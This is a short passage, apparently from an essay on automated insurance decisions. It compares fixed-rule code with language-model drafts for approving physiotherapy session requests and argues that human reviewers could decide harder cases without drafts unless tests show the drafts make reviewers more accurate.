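Replacing the language model with ordinary code is sometimes better, though Australia's system used fixed rules and still produced unlawful decisions. At the insurer, code could approve requests for a patient's first twelve physiotherapy sessions without a draft from the model. Requests for a thirteenth session still need a person's judgement, and a wrong refusal can do lasting harm. On these figures, the insurer would have good reason to let its reviewers decide those requests without drafts, unless its tests show that drafts make the reviewers more accurate.
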